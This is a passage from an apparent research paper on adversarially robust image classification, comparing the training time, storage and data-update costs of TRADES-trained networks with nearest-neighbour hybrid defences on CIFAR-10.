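| TRADES | 7,468 seconds | 0.00009 seconds |
| Ordinary network, stopped early | 100 seconds | 0.00009 seconds |
| 1-NN on pixels | 0.34 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |

Building the search index took 0.34 seconds. TRADES took about 22,000 times as long, because it generates new attacks at every training step. At the same speed, tuning it over 600 settings would take one card about 52 days for each of the 45 problems.

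A hybrid built on a robust network saves no training time, because the defender has to train the network adversarially before building the index. If the search took as long as it did on pixels, it would add about a tenth to the network's prediction time.

Storage is modest for CIFAR-10. With 1,024 features per image at four bytes each, the 50,000 training images take about 205 megabytes, and each exact search takes about 51 million multiplications. But the leading l-infinity network also trained on 300 million generated images. Storing features for all of them would take about 1.2 terabytes, and each exact search about 307 billion multiplications. A hybrid can avoid most of this storage and computation by using the generated images only for training.

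New data are easier to add to a hybrid because the network needs no retraining. Adding a labelled image can immediately correct a mistake or even introduce a new class. An adversarially trained network needs further training to learn from the same image, and the defender then has to check that it has not become less accurate or less robust on other images.

Adding examples does not make the features more robust, because they still come from the old network. If the network has not learned to separate a new class from the existing ones, the new examples may lie among those of another class and take votes from it. A new example can also reduce the margin of images that the hybrid already labels correctly. The defender therefore has to recompute any certificates and repeat the attacks after a substantial addition, which is slow and difficult for a hybrid.
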